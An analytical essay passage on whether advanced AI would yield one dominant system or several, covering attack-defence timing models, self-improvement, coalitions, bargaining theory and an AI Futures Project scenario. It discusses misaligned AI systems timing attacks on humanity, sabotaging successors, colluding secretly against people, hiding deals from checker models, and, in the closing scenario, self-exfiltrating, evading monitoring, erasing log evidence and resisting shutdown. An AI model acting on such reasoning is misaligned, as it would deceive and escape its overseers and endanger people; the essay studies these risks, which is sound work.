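Nobody knows these times, so the draft offers two ways to work with guesses. The simpler one requires only a guess at how the times rank by length. If a defence takes longer than an attack, the first system wins even with no lag. It also wins if the lag is longer than the attack time, because its rival is still in takeoff when the attack arrives. These two rules determine the winner in four of the six possible orderings.

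| Order, from longest to shortest | Result | Sample probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | One system prevails | 0.70 |
| Lag, defence, attack | One system prevails | 0.20 |
| Defence, attack, lag | One system prevails | 0.01 |
| Defence, lag, attack | One system prevails | 0.01 |
| Attack, lag, defence | Depends on the exact times | 0.04 |
| Attack, defence, lag | Depends on the exact times | 0.04 |

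The sample probabilities are those of an imagined person who expects the lag to last months and attacks and defences to take days, with a defence taking about half as long as an attack. The probabilities of the four settled orderings add up to 0.92, so this person cannot consistently give a unipolar outcome a lower probability than that. The other 0.08 could go either way, depending on whether the lag and the defence together take longer than the attack. With a ten-day attack, the attacker wins by a day if the lag is six days and the defence takes five. If the lag is four days and the defence takes three, the defender is ready three days early.

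The two orderings with the longest lag contribute 0.90 of the 0.92. The result is mostly a restatement of the belief that the second system is months behind and that attacks take days. Someone who expected short lags and slow attacks would get a much smaller lower bound from the same table.

The more precise method describes each time by a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean and a standard deviation. In the first example in the Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draft, the means are 60 for the lag, 6 for the attack time and 3 for the defence time, and the standard deviations are 3, 1 and 1. The draft gives no units, but we can think of the times as days. The attacker's margin is lag plus defence minus attack, which averages 60 + 3 − 6 = 57. If the three times vary independently, their variances add up to 9 + 1 + 1 = 11, so the margin has a standard deviation of about 3.3. Zero is about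 17 standard deviations below the mean, so the probability of a single winner is almost 1.

In the second example, the lag averages 15, the attack 30 and the defence 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. The margin now averages −12, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. The attacker wins only if the margin is at least about 2.75 standard deviations above its mean, which has a probability of about 0.003.

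Both answers are extreme because the examples assume that we know the times to within a few days. If we change only the standard deviation of the lag in the second example, from 3 to 10, the probability of a single winner rises from 0.003 to about 0.13. Anyone's real uncertainty about these times is surely greater than in the draft's examples, so a careful user of the model should rarely get an answer close to 0 or 1.

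### Is attack faster than defence?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that both conditions favouring a single winner are fairly likely. Their evidence that attack is faster comes from computer security. If a system has 100 weaknesses and the attacker and defender can each find one at random, the defender is safe only if both find the same one, a 1% chance. If the defender can find and repair 95, an attacker who finds one at random gets in only 5% of the time. So the offence-defence balance can favour attackers when both sides use few resources and defenders when both use many.

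The comparison with computer security is weak evidence about attack times in the model, because breaking into a computer once is much easier than permanently disabling an AI system with copies in many places. Defences in the model also have to be permanent, and security engineers have never built a permanent defence for any complex system. The comparison could therefore understate the time needed for both attack and defence, and the outcome depends on which it understates more.

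In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) argues the opposite case. Rivals only have to resist the leader, not dominate anyone, and a breakthrough that allows resistance usually takes less time. Wu adds that a leader cannot attack a project it does not know about. Wu's example is the atomic bomb. Chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and the first test explosion came in July 1945, but the United States still did not gain control of the world. Wu concludes only that we cannot neglect the possibility of competition among several systems, and one example can support little more than that.

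The atomic bomb does not fit the simplest version of the model well. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, about four years after the United States, and had no defence against a nuclear attack in the meantime. The United States perhaps had too few bombs to win, but it also did not attack, whereas the leader in the model attacks as soon as it can.

The lag depends partly on the number of developers. Having more of them tends to narrow the gaps between neighbours in the race, unless progress comes in unpredictable jumps. Some economists expect the number to fall because AI may be a natural monopoly, an industry in which one large firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several. Training a leading model is expensive, but answering one more question adds little to the cost, and a company with more users collects more training data. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly*, a forthcoming article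 listed on PhilPeople, disputes the claim.

Limiting the computing power or materials that AI systems can get can also affect the result. Suppose an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51. The attacker wins, because the defence isn't ready until day 101. If scarcity makes both take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days and the defence 75, while the lag stays at 51. The defender now wins, because it is ready on day 126, not counting takeoff, and the attack comes on day 150.

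Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein chose numbers very close to the boundary, where slowing both sides by slightly more than 2% would have been enough to protect the defender. Slowing helps only if defence is faster than attack to begin with, because slowing both by the same proportion then widens the gap between them until it exceeds the lag. Better AI that speeds up both sides has the opposite effect, since a lag of a few weeks matters more when attacks and defences take hours.

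### What changes when the systems can choose

The simple model assumes that the first system must attack and the second must defend, that both do so as soon as they can, that each knows which one is ahead, and that there are only two systems. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax these four assumptions in turn.

If attacking is a choice, the leader weighs its chance of winning against the cost of failing. It attacks when

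p × (value of winning) + (1 − p) × (value of failing) > value of not attacking,

where p is its own estimate of the chance of success. Suppose winning is worth 100 to it, peace 50 and a failed attack 40. It will attack whenever it thinks its chance is above one in six. If the others would punish a failed attack so severely that failing was worth −100, it would need a chance above three in four. A leader with the sample probabilities above would put its chance at 0.92 or more and attack in both cases. A defender will nearly always prepare, since a defence costs little compared with permanent defeat. The single winner therefore remains likely unless failure is expensive or the leader cares little about winning outright.

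Letting either system attack or defend has less effect. An attack by the trailing system succeeds only if its lag plus its attack time is shorter than the leader's defence time. With a lag of 10 days and an attack time of 20, it succeeds only if the leader needs more than 30 days to protect itself. The trailing system is also undefended while it prepares its attack, and the leader may strike first.

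Uncertainty about who is ahead matters more. A system might know that the gap is six months but think it equally likely to be ahead or behind. Its attack is then less likely to work and it faces a greater risk of being the victim, so preparing a defence becomes more attractive. Hiding capabilities from rivals would therefore make a single winner less likely in this model. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the systems cannot make deals, because in a negotiation each side may need to know how strong the other is.

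Adding more systems also helps the defenders, because an attacker must beat every one of them. If it had an independent 0.92 chance of beating each system, its chance of beating five would be about 0.66, and its chance of beating ten about 0.43. But the chances would not really be independent. If all ten ran on similar software, one method of attack might work on all of them, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend that developers build AI systems in different ways. They think several systems would be safer than one, but they acknowledge that having more developers makes it harder for humanity to agree not to build dangerous systems at all.

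All these versions assume that a finished defence always works, that there is only one round, that each system chooses without seeing what the other has chosen, and that the systems cannot avoid a fight by bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest replacing the perfect defence with a formula from the economics of conflict that converts each side's resources into a chance of winning. In one version of the formula, only the ratio of resources matters, so a leader that uses twice as much computing power as its rival might win two times out of three, whether the amounts are 2 and 1 or 200 and 100. In another, the difference matters, so a leader that keeps the same two-to-one advantage becomes almost certain to win as both amounts grow. Nobody knows which version would fit a conflict between AI systems.

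### When a lead becomes decisive

Recursive self-improvement gives a system's owner an overwhelming advantage only if the time it takes the system's capability to double is much shorter than its lead over rivals. Suppose one system improves itself and its nearest rival follows the same path three months later. If capability, measured for example by the amount of research a system can do in a day, doubles every week, the leader is about 13 doublings ahead, which makes it about 2^13 = 8,192 times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is only about 1.4 times as capable.

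Doubling times of a week or less seemed more plausible when people expected an AI to think at the speed of a computer chip, which performs billions of operations a second. Today's models need an enormous number of operations for each word they produce. Training a large new model also takes months, so a three-month lead may mean no more than one extra generation of models. Other improvements could be much faster. An AI system could rewrite the software around a model in hours, and a system that kept learning without a new training run might also improve much faster than current ones, though we don't know how far such learning could go.

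The next condition concerns returns, meaning how much further progress each improvement makes possible. If returns diminish, the follower catches up, but if they increase, growth speeds up and the gap widens. The table shows the leader's capability divided by the follower's in four invented cases where the leader is three months ahead.

| How capability grows | Month 6 | Month 9 | Month 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
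| Doubles every week | 8,192 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Doubles every six months | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Slows down, growing with the square of time | 4.0 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Speeds up, tending to infinity at month 12 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

In the accelerating case, the leader is about 31 times as capable as its rival three days before the end of month 12. Real growth would have to slow before becoming infinite, and the question is how far ahead the leader would be by then. The existing evidence on returns leans towards slowing. Each further improvement of the same size in a language model's predictions has required multiplying the training resources. Progress over the past decade was also steady while spending and staff grew quickly, so it may show only that more effort produces more results. But this evidence comes from people improving AI, and it may not apply to AI systems doing the same work.

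Even a system far ahead in research would have to turn that lead into power before the others caught up. Breaking into rival developers' computers is probably the quickest way. The attacker could delete the rival models, or leave small errors in them that nobody notices for months. Defenders would have nearly as capable systems looking for intruders, so the outcome would depend heavily on whether computer security favoured attack or defence at the time. Winning elections or buying up the industry takes years, which seems too slow in a close race.

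Manipulation is harder to place on this scale. A leading system could discourage a rival's engineers or fill the research literature with convincing false results, and either tactic might take effect within months. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question whether a national project could win a decisive advantage through propaganda and extremely effective persuasion, without a physical attack or a cyberattack. It also warns that advanced AI systems will probably have goals of their own, so a government that relied on one to dominate the world might not end up in control.

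*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) sets a very high standard for a decisive advantage, requiring effective countermeasures against every possible move by the opponents. Among states, those moves include nuclear retaliation. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. A system could be thousands of times better at research than its rivals and still not know where all their nuclear-armed submarines are. Neither the Lag-Attack-Defense model nor the arithmetic of doubling times includes this condition.

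An outright early victory therefore seems hard to achieve. The leader needs a loop that runs many times within its lead, returns that stay high, and a method of attack that works before others can copy the loop. When developers are months apart and training takes months, several surviving systems seem more likely than one. Even a competitor that cannot win therefore has a reason to stay close, because doing so leaves the leader less time.

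### Coalitions against a leader

A leading AI system that cannot disable its rivals quickly has to coexist with them, and they can combine against it. If the leader has 40 units of power and four rivals have 15 each, it can beat any two of them together, but three have a combined 45. Such a balancing coalition can contain the leader even if none of its members catches up.

In strategy games such as *Civilization*, the largest empire often keeps growing because its land supports more cities, more science and bigger armies, which win more land. Against computer opponents, this usually continues until the player has won. Human opponents can anticipate this and ally against whoever is ahead. European states fought many coalition wars for similar reasons in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, even though slow communication made joint action much harder than it is in a game. AI systems could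 exchange messages instantly, so if they understood the danger as well as human players do, several of them could share power for a long time through shifting alliances.

But a coalition has to form before it can contain anyone. In the *Iliad*, Hera's plan to restrain Zeus failed when the first god she asked refused. The leader in the example is safe if any two of its four rivals stay out, so it does not need to defeat the coalition. It could offer two rivals something they want, or convince them that their allies are about to betray them. A single forged message might help the leader more than months of growth, so systems in a multipolar world have a strong motive to manipulate one another.

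Whether a world with an uncontained leader counts as unipolar depends on the definition. William Wohlforth, a scholar of international relations quoted in doc.surf's *Polarity international relations*, calls a system unipolar only when "a counterbalance is impossible". By that standard, the world in which the leader has 40 units is not unipolar, because the others could unite against it, even if they never do. Homer's Olympus would be unipolar if Zeus's boast about the golden rope were true.

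Coalitions also have to form before the leader outgrows them. Suppose one of five systems starts with 40% of the total power. If all five double their power every six months, the leader's share never changes and the others can wait. If the others take seven months to double, the leader has more power than all four combined after about two years. Until then the others could still win together, but it gets harder each month, and the difference in growth rates is so small that they might not notice it until late.

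In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo described a view he often heard, that AI will develop like the Industrial Revolution, with many projects trading and stealing technology, and that coalitions will counterbalance whoever is in front. He argued from historical analogies that one project might still win. In the later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that one of his key arguments had an important flaw, and he advised against including the original post in a collection of the year's best work.

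Faster research can make a lead more valuable. If research runs 20 times faster, three months of it are worth five years at the old pace. Armies five years apart in technology often fight on fairly equal terms, but a lead of a few such periods could amount to decades. This assumes that the lead stays the same in calendar time while research accelerates. If imitation speeds up as well, the followers might be only a few days behind.

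States might also act before there is a leader to contain. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) expects that some governments, fearing a rival's monopoly on superintelligence, may turn to preventive action. This form of balancing, by sabotage or force, could prevent a decisive advantage even if the technology made one possible. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that choose whether to race or pause, depending on the gap in capability between them and how much harm a catastrophe would do. It sets the chance of catastrophe at 15%, based on expert surveys. In one of its four cases, both states race although they expect to be ruined, because each fears the other's head start more. In another, both would rather pause together, and the result depends on whether they trust each other. The number of competitors in a race therefore depends partly on what states believe about the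 race.

### How a small lead could become permanent

A country or an AI company might also outgrow everyone else without attacking them. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (Davidson, 2025) examines this possibility for countries. AGI here means AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. If all economies grow at the same exponential rate, their relative sizes do not change. But AGI might make growth speed up for a time, and an initial lead would then get larger, as in the accelerating row of the table above. Forethought, the research organisation that published the essay, says the leading country might produce over 99% of the world's output, but only if it tried hard to do so.

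For a country to go from a quarter of world output to 99%, the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's has to rise from 1/3 to 99. That is a factor of about 300, or a little over eight doublings. With a small, constant advantage in growth rate, this would take a long time, but if growth accelerated for long enough, it might take a few years.

This route is harder for a coalition to block because the leader does nothing obviously hostile. It trades, invests and breaks no international norms, and at each point its partners may do better by trading with it than by joining an embargo. Forethought makes clear that the essay deliberately sets aside whether other countries would intervene by force. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, thought that even a small nation could do it with a large enough head start, definitely with years and perhaps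 with months, provided nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. A balancing coalition would respond in these ways, so the commenter and the people who expect coalitions disagree mainly about whether other countries would act.

They also disagree about how fast technology spreads. The same reader expected leaks and spying to decline sharply once AI systems did the sensitive work, because no human employees would know the secrets and the AI systems would be easy to keep quiet. Wu accepts that AI systems may keep secrets better than people but notes that rivals can make the same discoveries independently. Human empires and companies tend to become less efficient as they grow, because their members pursue their own interests and messages travel slowly. Size would slow AI systems down much less if copies of one model really shared a goal and could exchange information almost instantly.

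The most speculative way for one system to prevail is by settling space first. If attacking a well-established settlement across enormous distances is much harder than defending it, whoever settles a region first may keep it permanently. A system would then need only to control who can leave Earth, and could let its rivals survive and even prosper there while its own probes claimed nearly everything else. To make a small lead on Earth permanent in this way, it would have to stop every rival launch for a very long time, perhaps thousands of years or far more, since one successful launch could start an independent settlement. Its rivals would also have strong reasons to fight over launches, or to agree on how to divide space, before the first probes left.

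### Inputs that nobody can measure yet

The lag is the easiest to estimate of the three times that matter in the Lag-Attack-Defense model, because researchers can compare when different developers release systems of similar ability. But the lag in the model is the interval between the starts of two takeoffs, and there is no agreed way to recognise when a takeoff starts. A developer might also use its best system internally for months before anyone outside knew about it.

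Attack time is much harder to estimate. Nobody has seen one AI system permanently disempower another, so there are no past cases to measure. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* still lists as open questions what a decisive strategic advantage would look like and what level of intelligence it would require. Without knowing what the attack is, we cannot estimate how long it takes to prepare. Defence time is hard to estimate for the same reasons, and also because a defender may never be able to tell that its defence is complete.

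Developers could in principle measure the doubling time of self-improvement and its returns by recording how much work their AI systems contribute and how much that work speeds up research. They would need to separate this effect from those of money and chips, which have been growing at the same time. Even a good measurement would describe returns only at the current level of ability, and the disagreement is about returns at levels no system has reached.

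The strength of coalitions may be the hardest input to measure, because it depends on what AI systems would want and whether they could trust each other's promises. The Lag-Attack-Defense model leaves out bargaining. If AI systems could make binding agreements, a leader and its rivals might divide the world according to their strength without fighting.

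## Whether rival AI systems would fight, bargain or join forces

An AI system that wanted the whole world for its own goal would have to defeat humanity and also every other AI system with the same ambition. Waiting helps with the first task, because the system gathers knowledge and resources. It hurts with the second, because developers keep releasing new systems. A simple model from 2022 treats the situation as a battle royale, a fight that goes on until one contestant is left, and puts both effects into one fraction:

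chance of final victory = chance of defeating humanity ÷ effective number of AI systems

If ten equally matched AI systems fight for control of the world after humanity has lost, each has a one in ten chance of winning. Real systems would not be equally matched, so the ten is an "effective" number of rivals, adjusted for their strength. A newcomer with fewer faults and more training data might count as two rivals, and one that an established system could cripple on its first day might count as half a rival.

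The number of rival AI systems could grow quickly, because even an update can create a rival. Suppose the first version of a program has the goal of making blue paperclips, and its developers change the training so that the second version's goal is to make red ones. A world full of red paperclips would be worth nothing under the first version's goal, so the first version would have a reason to sabotage its replacement or impersonate it.

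### When to strike in a fight with one winner

The table follows a system that starts alone, with a 1% chance of defeating humanity. In the first case, its chance doubles every year until it reaches 100%, while the number of systems is multiplied by 1.5 each year. The last column swaps the two rates.

| Year | Chance of defeating humanity | Number of systems | Chance of final victory | Final victory, rates swapped |
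|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 8% | 3.4 | 2.4% | 0.42% |
| 6 | 64% | 11.4 | 5.6% | 0.18% |
| 8 | 100% | 25.6 | 3.9% | 0.10% |

In the first case the system should wait between six and seven years, when its chance of final victory peaks at just under 7%. After that it cannot get better at defeating humanity, and each new rival lowers its chance of final victory. It should also prefer a quick plan to a reliable one. A plan that reached a 50% chance after three years and never improved would face only 3.4 systems, for a final chance of about 15%.

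With the rates swapped, each year of waiting cuts the system's chance of success by a quarter, so it should attack at once, even though it will almost certainly fail. The same is true for any starting chance, even one in a million, so the model predicts a stream of hopeless attacks from weak systems.

A weak system could instead slow the arrival of rivals. It might sabotage AI companies, or arrange for a competing system to carry out an attack that kills hundreds of people and frightens governments into restricting new AI. Suppose it does this in year 3 of the swapped case, halving its chance of final victory, and the number of systems then grows by a factor of only 1.2 a year. Its chance drops to 0.2% but recovers and peaks at about 2% in year 13. If the campaign took six years to work, the chance would never get back to 1%, even without the initial halving.

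It could also join forces with other systems. Allies that pool their knowledge may gain power faster than new rivals appear, and they can destroy any newcomer that refuses to join. For people this is probably the worst case, since several systems working together make fewer mistakes than one. But each ally expects to fight the others eventually, and whoever strikes first has an advantage. The model illustrates this with invented payoffs, the first system's before the second's:

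| | Second system attacks | Second system waits |
|---|---|---|
| First system attacks | 20, 20 | 51, 10 |
| First system waits | 10, 51 | 50, 50 |

Whatever the second system does, the first does better by attacking. It gets 20 rather than 10 if the second attacks, and 51 rather than 50 if the second waits. The same is true for the second system, so both attack and get 20, although both would have got 50 by waiting. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory, but here it depends on a one-point difference. If attacking a system that waits gave 49 instead of 51, each system would wait as long as it expected the other to wait.

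People often escape such dilemmas by letting a third party punish whoever attacks first. Here the only third party with enough power would be another AI system, which aims to eliminate both. Unequal growth also makes an alliance less stable, because the slower members have a reason to attack before they fall too far behind. Any member can also report the others to humans, which removes a competitor and wins human trust.

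The scenario so far assumes that the AI systems defeat humanity first and fight each other later. But if the attack that defeats humanity would also destroy the other AI systems, those systems have a reason to help people stop the attacker. The next system that comes close to attacking would then meet the same resistance. People would belong to a balancing coalition whose membership changes with each attempt. They could use the coalition against one or a few AI systems, but a plan by people to shut down the electricity grid would threaten every system and unite them against humanity.

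Nobody has measured any of these growth rates, and a real system's chance of defeating humanity might level off at a tiny figure rather than reach 100%. The model is still useful because it predicts that if many misaligned systems were competing and none could win quickly, some would attack early, sabotage their successors or inform on each other. People would then probably see warning signs long before a successful takeover.

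The model's most doubtful assumption is that only one goal can win. A system that wants red paperclips and a system that wants blue ones could agree to fill 70% of the available space with red and 30% with blue. If a system values twice as many paperclips twice as much, a guaranteed half of the space is worth as much to it as a 50% chance of getting all of it. Because a fight would also destroy resources, the guaranteed half is worth more than fighting at those odds. The assumption does hold for goals that are incompatible with any other system's goal, such as wanting no blue paperclips to exist anywhere.

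### Why a deal usually beats a fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight, given that war harms both sides. If they knew what the result would be, they could agree to it without fighting. Although they can't know this in advance, they can still bargain over a settlement based on each side's chances of winning.

Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and the fight costs each side 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A prefers any share above 0.5 to a fight. B prefers any deal that leaves it more than 0.3, which means any deal that gives A less than 0.7. Both therefore prefer every division between 0.5 and 0.7 to fighting. In general, if p is A's chance of winning and the costs are c for A and d for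 B, the range of acceptable shares for A runs from

p − c to p + d

and its width is the combined cost of the fight. More destructive weapons widen it. A much stronger A moves the whole range upwards but does not close it, so a strong system can usually get most of what it wants without attacking anyone.

The argument depends on three assumptions. First, there is some true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Second, neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake. Third, the parties can divide the prize finely enough to find a share inside the range. Fearon thought the third assumption fails less often than people suppose, because states can add money or concessions on other issues, or draw lots. Mafia families have reportedly used lotteries to share out construction contracts instead of fighting over them.

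Two AI systems might dispute something that seems hard to divide, such as whose goals a single powerful successor should have. They could draw lots, but the loser would have to accept the result even though it could still fight. The political scientist Powell (2006) argued that wars over indivisible prizes happen because the parties can't commit to an agreement, so indivisibility is not a separate cause of war.

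The argument for bargaining doesn't show that third parties would be safe. Like Hera and Zeus trading cities, two AI systems could both gain from a deal in which everything they trade comes from people.

### Secrets, shifting power and first strikes

Deals can fail because each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't. Suppose A believes it would win with probability 0.8, while B puts A's chance at 0.5. If fighting would lose each side a tenth of the prize's value, A demands at least 0.7 of the prize and B at least 0.4, which add up to more than the whole. Talking may not help, since each side gains from seeming stronger than it is. Before their war of 1904, Japan knew more than Russia did about how good the Japanese army was. According to Fearon, the Japanese could not simply announce this, because the Russians had no reason to believe them, and explaining how they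 planned to win would have made winning harder.

This difficulty might be greater for AI systems. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, which applies Fearon's theory to states racing for superintelligence, repeats a story that the Soviet Union flew the same planes over a parade several times to make its air force look larger. Satellites can now count tanks and estimate the size of a data centre, but they cannot show which programs run inside it. Goldstein adds in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that an AI's abilities are hard to measure, its reasoning is hard to read, and a war with AI systems would have no precedent from which to estimate the odds.

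Secrecy makes systems more cautious in the Lag-Attack-Defense model, but once they can bargain, secrecy can make them demand more than there is to share.

Deals can also fail when both sides know everything, if their relative power is about to change. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.6 today but will be 0.95 next year. Next year A will prefer peace only if it gets at least 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85, which leaves B at most 0.15. B can get 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 by fighting now. A would promise B a permanent share of 0.35 to avoid the fight, but B knows that A will have no reason to keep the promise next year. This is called a commitment problem, and it can lead to war.

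A could try to compensate B in advance. Fearon allowed for this in a version with many periods, in which the most A can do is to give B everything in the first one. Let p₁ be A's chance of winning now and p₂ its chance in every later period, and let δ be the weight that each side puts on the next period compared with the present one. B attacks in the first period if

δp₂ − p₁ > d(1 − δ)²

where d is B's cost of fighting, on a scale where controlling everything for one period is worth 1. With δ = 0.9, controlling everything for ever is worth 10. A war that costs a tenth of that has d = 1, and the right-hand side is 0.01. If A starts at 0.6, B attacks as soon as it expects A's chance to rise above about 0.68. A patient rival therefore does not need to expect a collapse in its position before it prefers to fight.

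B may attack even if it has no fear that A will ever attack it, because it expects A to set terms for peace next year that B will dislike. The faster AI systems improve, the larger these shifts in power become. For this reason, Goldstein expects that sudden jumps in ability will make credible bargains difficult, and recommends capping improvements. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* gives a chance above 50% that a country which developed superintelligence alone would then gain a decisive strategic advantage. Nobody could afterwards punish that country for breaking a treaty, so its rivals might rationally go to war to stop it from developing superintelligence, even if they would have been happy to share the benefits.

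A rising power can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of its new strength, as European states did when they let rivals take compensating territory. An AI system might hand over chips or publish its methods. But chips and territory are sources of power, so conceding them can cause another commitment problem. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands, partly because it expected him to use them to demand more. An AI system that gave up a data centre to keep the peace would face the same risk, because its rival could use the data centre to grow stronger before they bargained again.

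A first-strike advantage can prevent a stable peace even when power is not shifting. Fearon's analogy is two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeating the game does not help, because a dead gunslinger cannot retaliate. No peaceful division is stable if striking first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of fighting. If each side's cost is 0.1, the threshold is 0.2.

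Fearon doubted that such extreme cases are common. European leaders in July 1914 thought that attacking first would bring a very large advantage, but he found none who concluded that this made war inevitable. They had all lived at peace with the same weapons until then. A smaller advantage narrows the range of stable deals, which makes other problems harder to solve. Fearon's argument is a reason to distrust the payoff table of the battle-royale model, in which even a small advantage destroys every alliance. But one AI system might disable another much faster than any army could move in 1914, which would make the extreme case more realistic.

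### Whether AI systems could keep promises better than states

Unlike states, computer programs might be able to prove that they will keep an agreement, because one program can read another's code. In the prisoner's dilemma, each AI system could send a negotiating program in its place, with instructions to cooperate only if the other program's code shows that it will cooperate in return. A program written to cheat would gain no advantage, because the other program would detect this and refuse to cooperate. The programs could negotiate inside a sealed environment that reveals only the outcome, so neither system would have to show its code to its rival.

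This works well for short programs that both sides agree to obey, but it is much less clear that it works for the AI systems themselves. A system could show its rival one program and run another. An AI model consists of billions of numbers that even its developers struggle to interpret, and its goals may not be stored in one part that a rival could inspect. Letting a rival inspect the model would also help the rival look for inputs that make it fail.

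Two rival systems could merge by building a joint successor that pursues both their goals, weighted by each system's strength. Or they could build a separate enforcer powerful enough to punish whichever of them broke their agreement. Their treaty would then amount to a singleton. Under either plan, both systems would have to check that the new one has the goals they agreed on. Human developers face the same alignment problem, but here each builder may also be trying to secretly build in an advantage for itself.

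*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that superintelligent systems would probably solve the commitment problem, because even people could solve it in principle and much more capable minds should find it easier. It adds that each system could then specify its own values exactly enough to share them. This is plausible for systems far beyond human ability, but it leaves open when they would reach that point. The dangerous period for everyone else may come earlier, when the systems are strong enough to fight but can't yet commit to agreements.

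States have fewer options of this kind, although AI could give them more. Reliable lie detection would make it harder for a leader to sign a treaty in bad faith. A superintelligence that refused to help its own country disempower others would also make that country's promises more credible, if outsiders could confirm that the refusal was real.

Rivals may also find it easier to reach a deal before they know who will win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* compares early deals to insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract while nobody knows whether lightning will strike the house, but not after it has struck. Similarly, two powers that are equally likely to win a race might agree that the winner should give the loser a fifth of the proceeds. Once one has won, it has nothing to gain from such a deal. But people who settle the distant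 future early do so before they understand it well. An early deal also needs some way to hold the winner to it.

### Whether people would be part of the deal

People may be worse off if AI systems get better at committing to each other by methods that people cannot use. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this argument in an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals sharing the world with humanity. He thinks they would naturally cooperate with each other and not with humanity, because people cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code and so cannot take part in agreements that depend on reading it.

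Yudkowsky's example addresses developers who hope to use one AI system to check another. People ask a system with a secret goal of making staples to design very small machines, and they ask a second system, with a secret goal of making paperclips, to check the designs for danger. The designer does not know the checker's goal, but it can commit itself to giving half the universe to any checker that lets a dangerous design through. If the checker can verify this commitment, it approves the design, and the two have made a deal without exchanging any messages that people could intercept. In a simpler version, the designer hides code in its plans for a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between the two systems, and only the checker is clever enough to notice it.

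*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* reaches a similar conclusion without exotic assumptions. Suppose the police question three suspects separately, before they can agree on a story. Two of them know each other well enough to guess what alibi the other will invent, so their accounts match and the third suspect's stands out as a lie. The two friends had nothing against him, but they could not predict what he would say. Similarly, AI systems might be able to predict each other better than they can predict people, and so end up cooperating at people's expense without any hostility towards them.

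Mutual understanding is weaker support for this conclusion than it first appears, at least for the systems that come before superintelligence. These systems learn from human writing and talk to people all day, so they may communicate with people about as well as with each other. People also have better access to the code at first. A company can examine every number inside its own model and run thousands of tests on it, while a competitor's AI system would normally see only the model's outputs. The simpler collusion that researchers have provoked in laboratories doesn't require inspecting code, but it also lacks the guarantees that Yudkowsky's example depends on.

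People also control the power supply and the courts, so they could promise an AI system continued operation or property in exchange for honesty about its rivals. The usual objection is that a superintelligence would not need to bargain for anything it could get by trickery, such as release from confinement. So the value of human offers depends partly on how well people resist manipulation.

Whether two sides bargain also depends on how unequal they are in power. Goldstein restricts his analysis to AI systems of roughly human-level power, because an overwhelmingly stronger side would lose almost nothing by fighting and so has no reason to negotiate. In the bargaining formula, the stronger side's chance of winning, p, approaches 1 and its losses from fighting, c, approach 0, so the smallest share it will accept approaches everything. Twenty evenly matched superintelligences would still lose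 a lot by fighting each other, so they would have reasons to bargain among themselves that they would not have with people.

Goldstein sees a further obstacle to agreements between people and AI systems when the two sides are closer in strength. Human armies can limit a war by sparing cities or stopping at a river, because each side has cities and borders and expects the other to respect the same limit. An AI system may have no civilians or territory. Two AI systems would be more alike, and could perhaps agree to leave each other's stored copies alone, an agreement that would be of little use to a human army. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems territory or a place in democratic institutions, so that people and AI systems have more in common to protect.

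### The scenario of January 2026

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) works through most of these possibilities in a single story. It modifies the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, so that the leading American company, OpenBrain, has two competitors only a month behind it, and OpenBrain's misaligned system, Agent-4, resists attempts to shut it down. The story is set in 2027, although the group does not present that year as its central estimate for superhuman AI.

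Agent-4 becomes superhuman at AI research in September. It expects OpenBrain to discover that its goals differ from the company's, and it wants to escape to somewhere it will have computers to run on. It uses its work on OpenBrain's security to let Chinese hackers steal it, and they never learn that it helped them. Deep-1, the AI system at the Chinese company DeepCent, is also misaligned. It starts a few copies of Agent-4, evades the company's monitoring and talks to them in secret. The two systems agree to cooperate and spread hundreds of thousands of linked copies through DeepCent's operations. Each would prefer to cooperate only until it could seize power alone. The link between them works as a commitment because neither gets that opportunity.

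Meanwhile an OpenBrain memo about Agent-4 leaks to the press. The President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, a system from OpenBrain's competitor Elaris Labs, to test each other's alignment. In a week they run hundreds of tests that would have taken people months to devise. They decode each other's memories, set each other tasks and look for signs of deception. Elara-3 is aligned and becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is not. But Agent-4 has already removed the worst evidence from its own logs, and it points out everything in Elara-3's record that looks suspicious. Human scientists find the results ambiguous. The government decides that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned and orders OpenBrain to shut it down. In China, Deep-1 nudges the experts towards the view that the Americans rejected Agent-4 for refusing to serve their ambitions.

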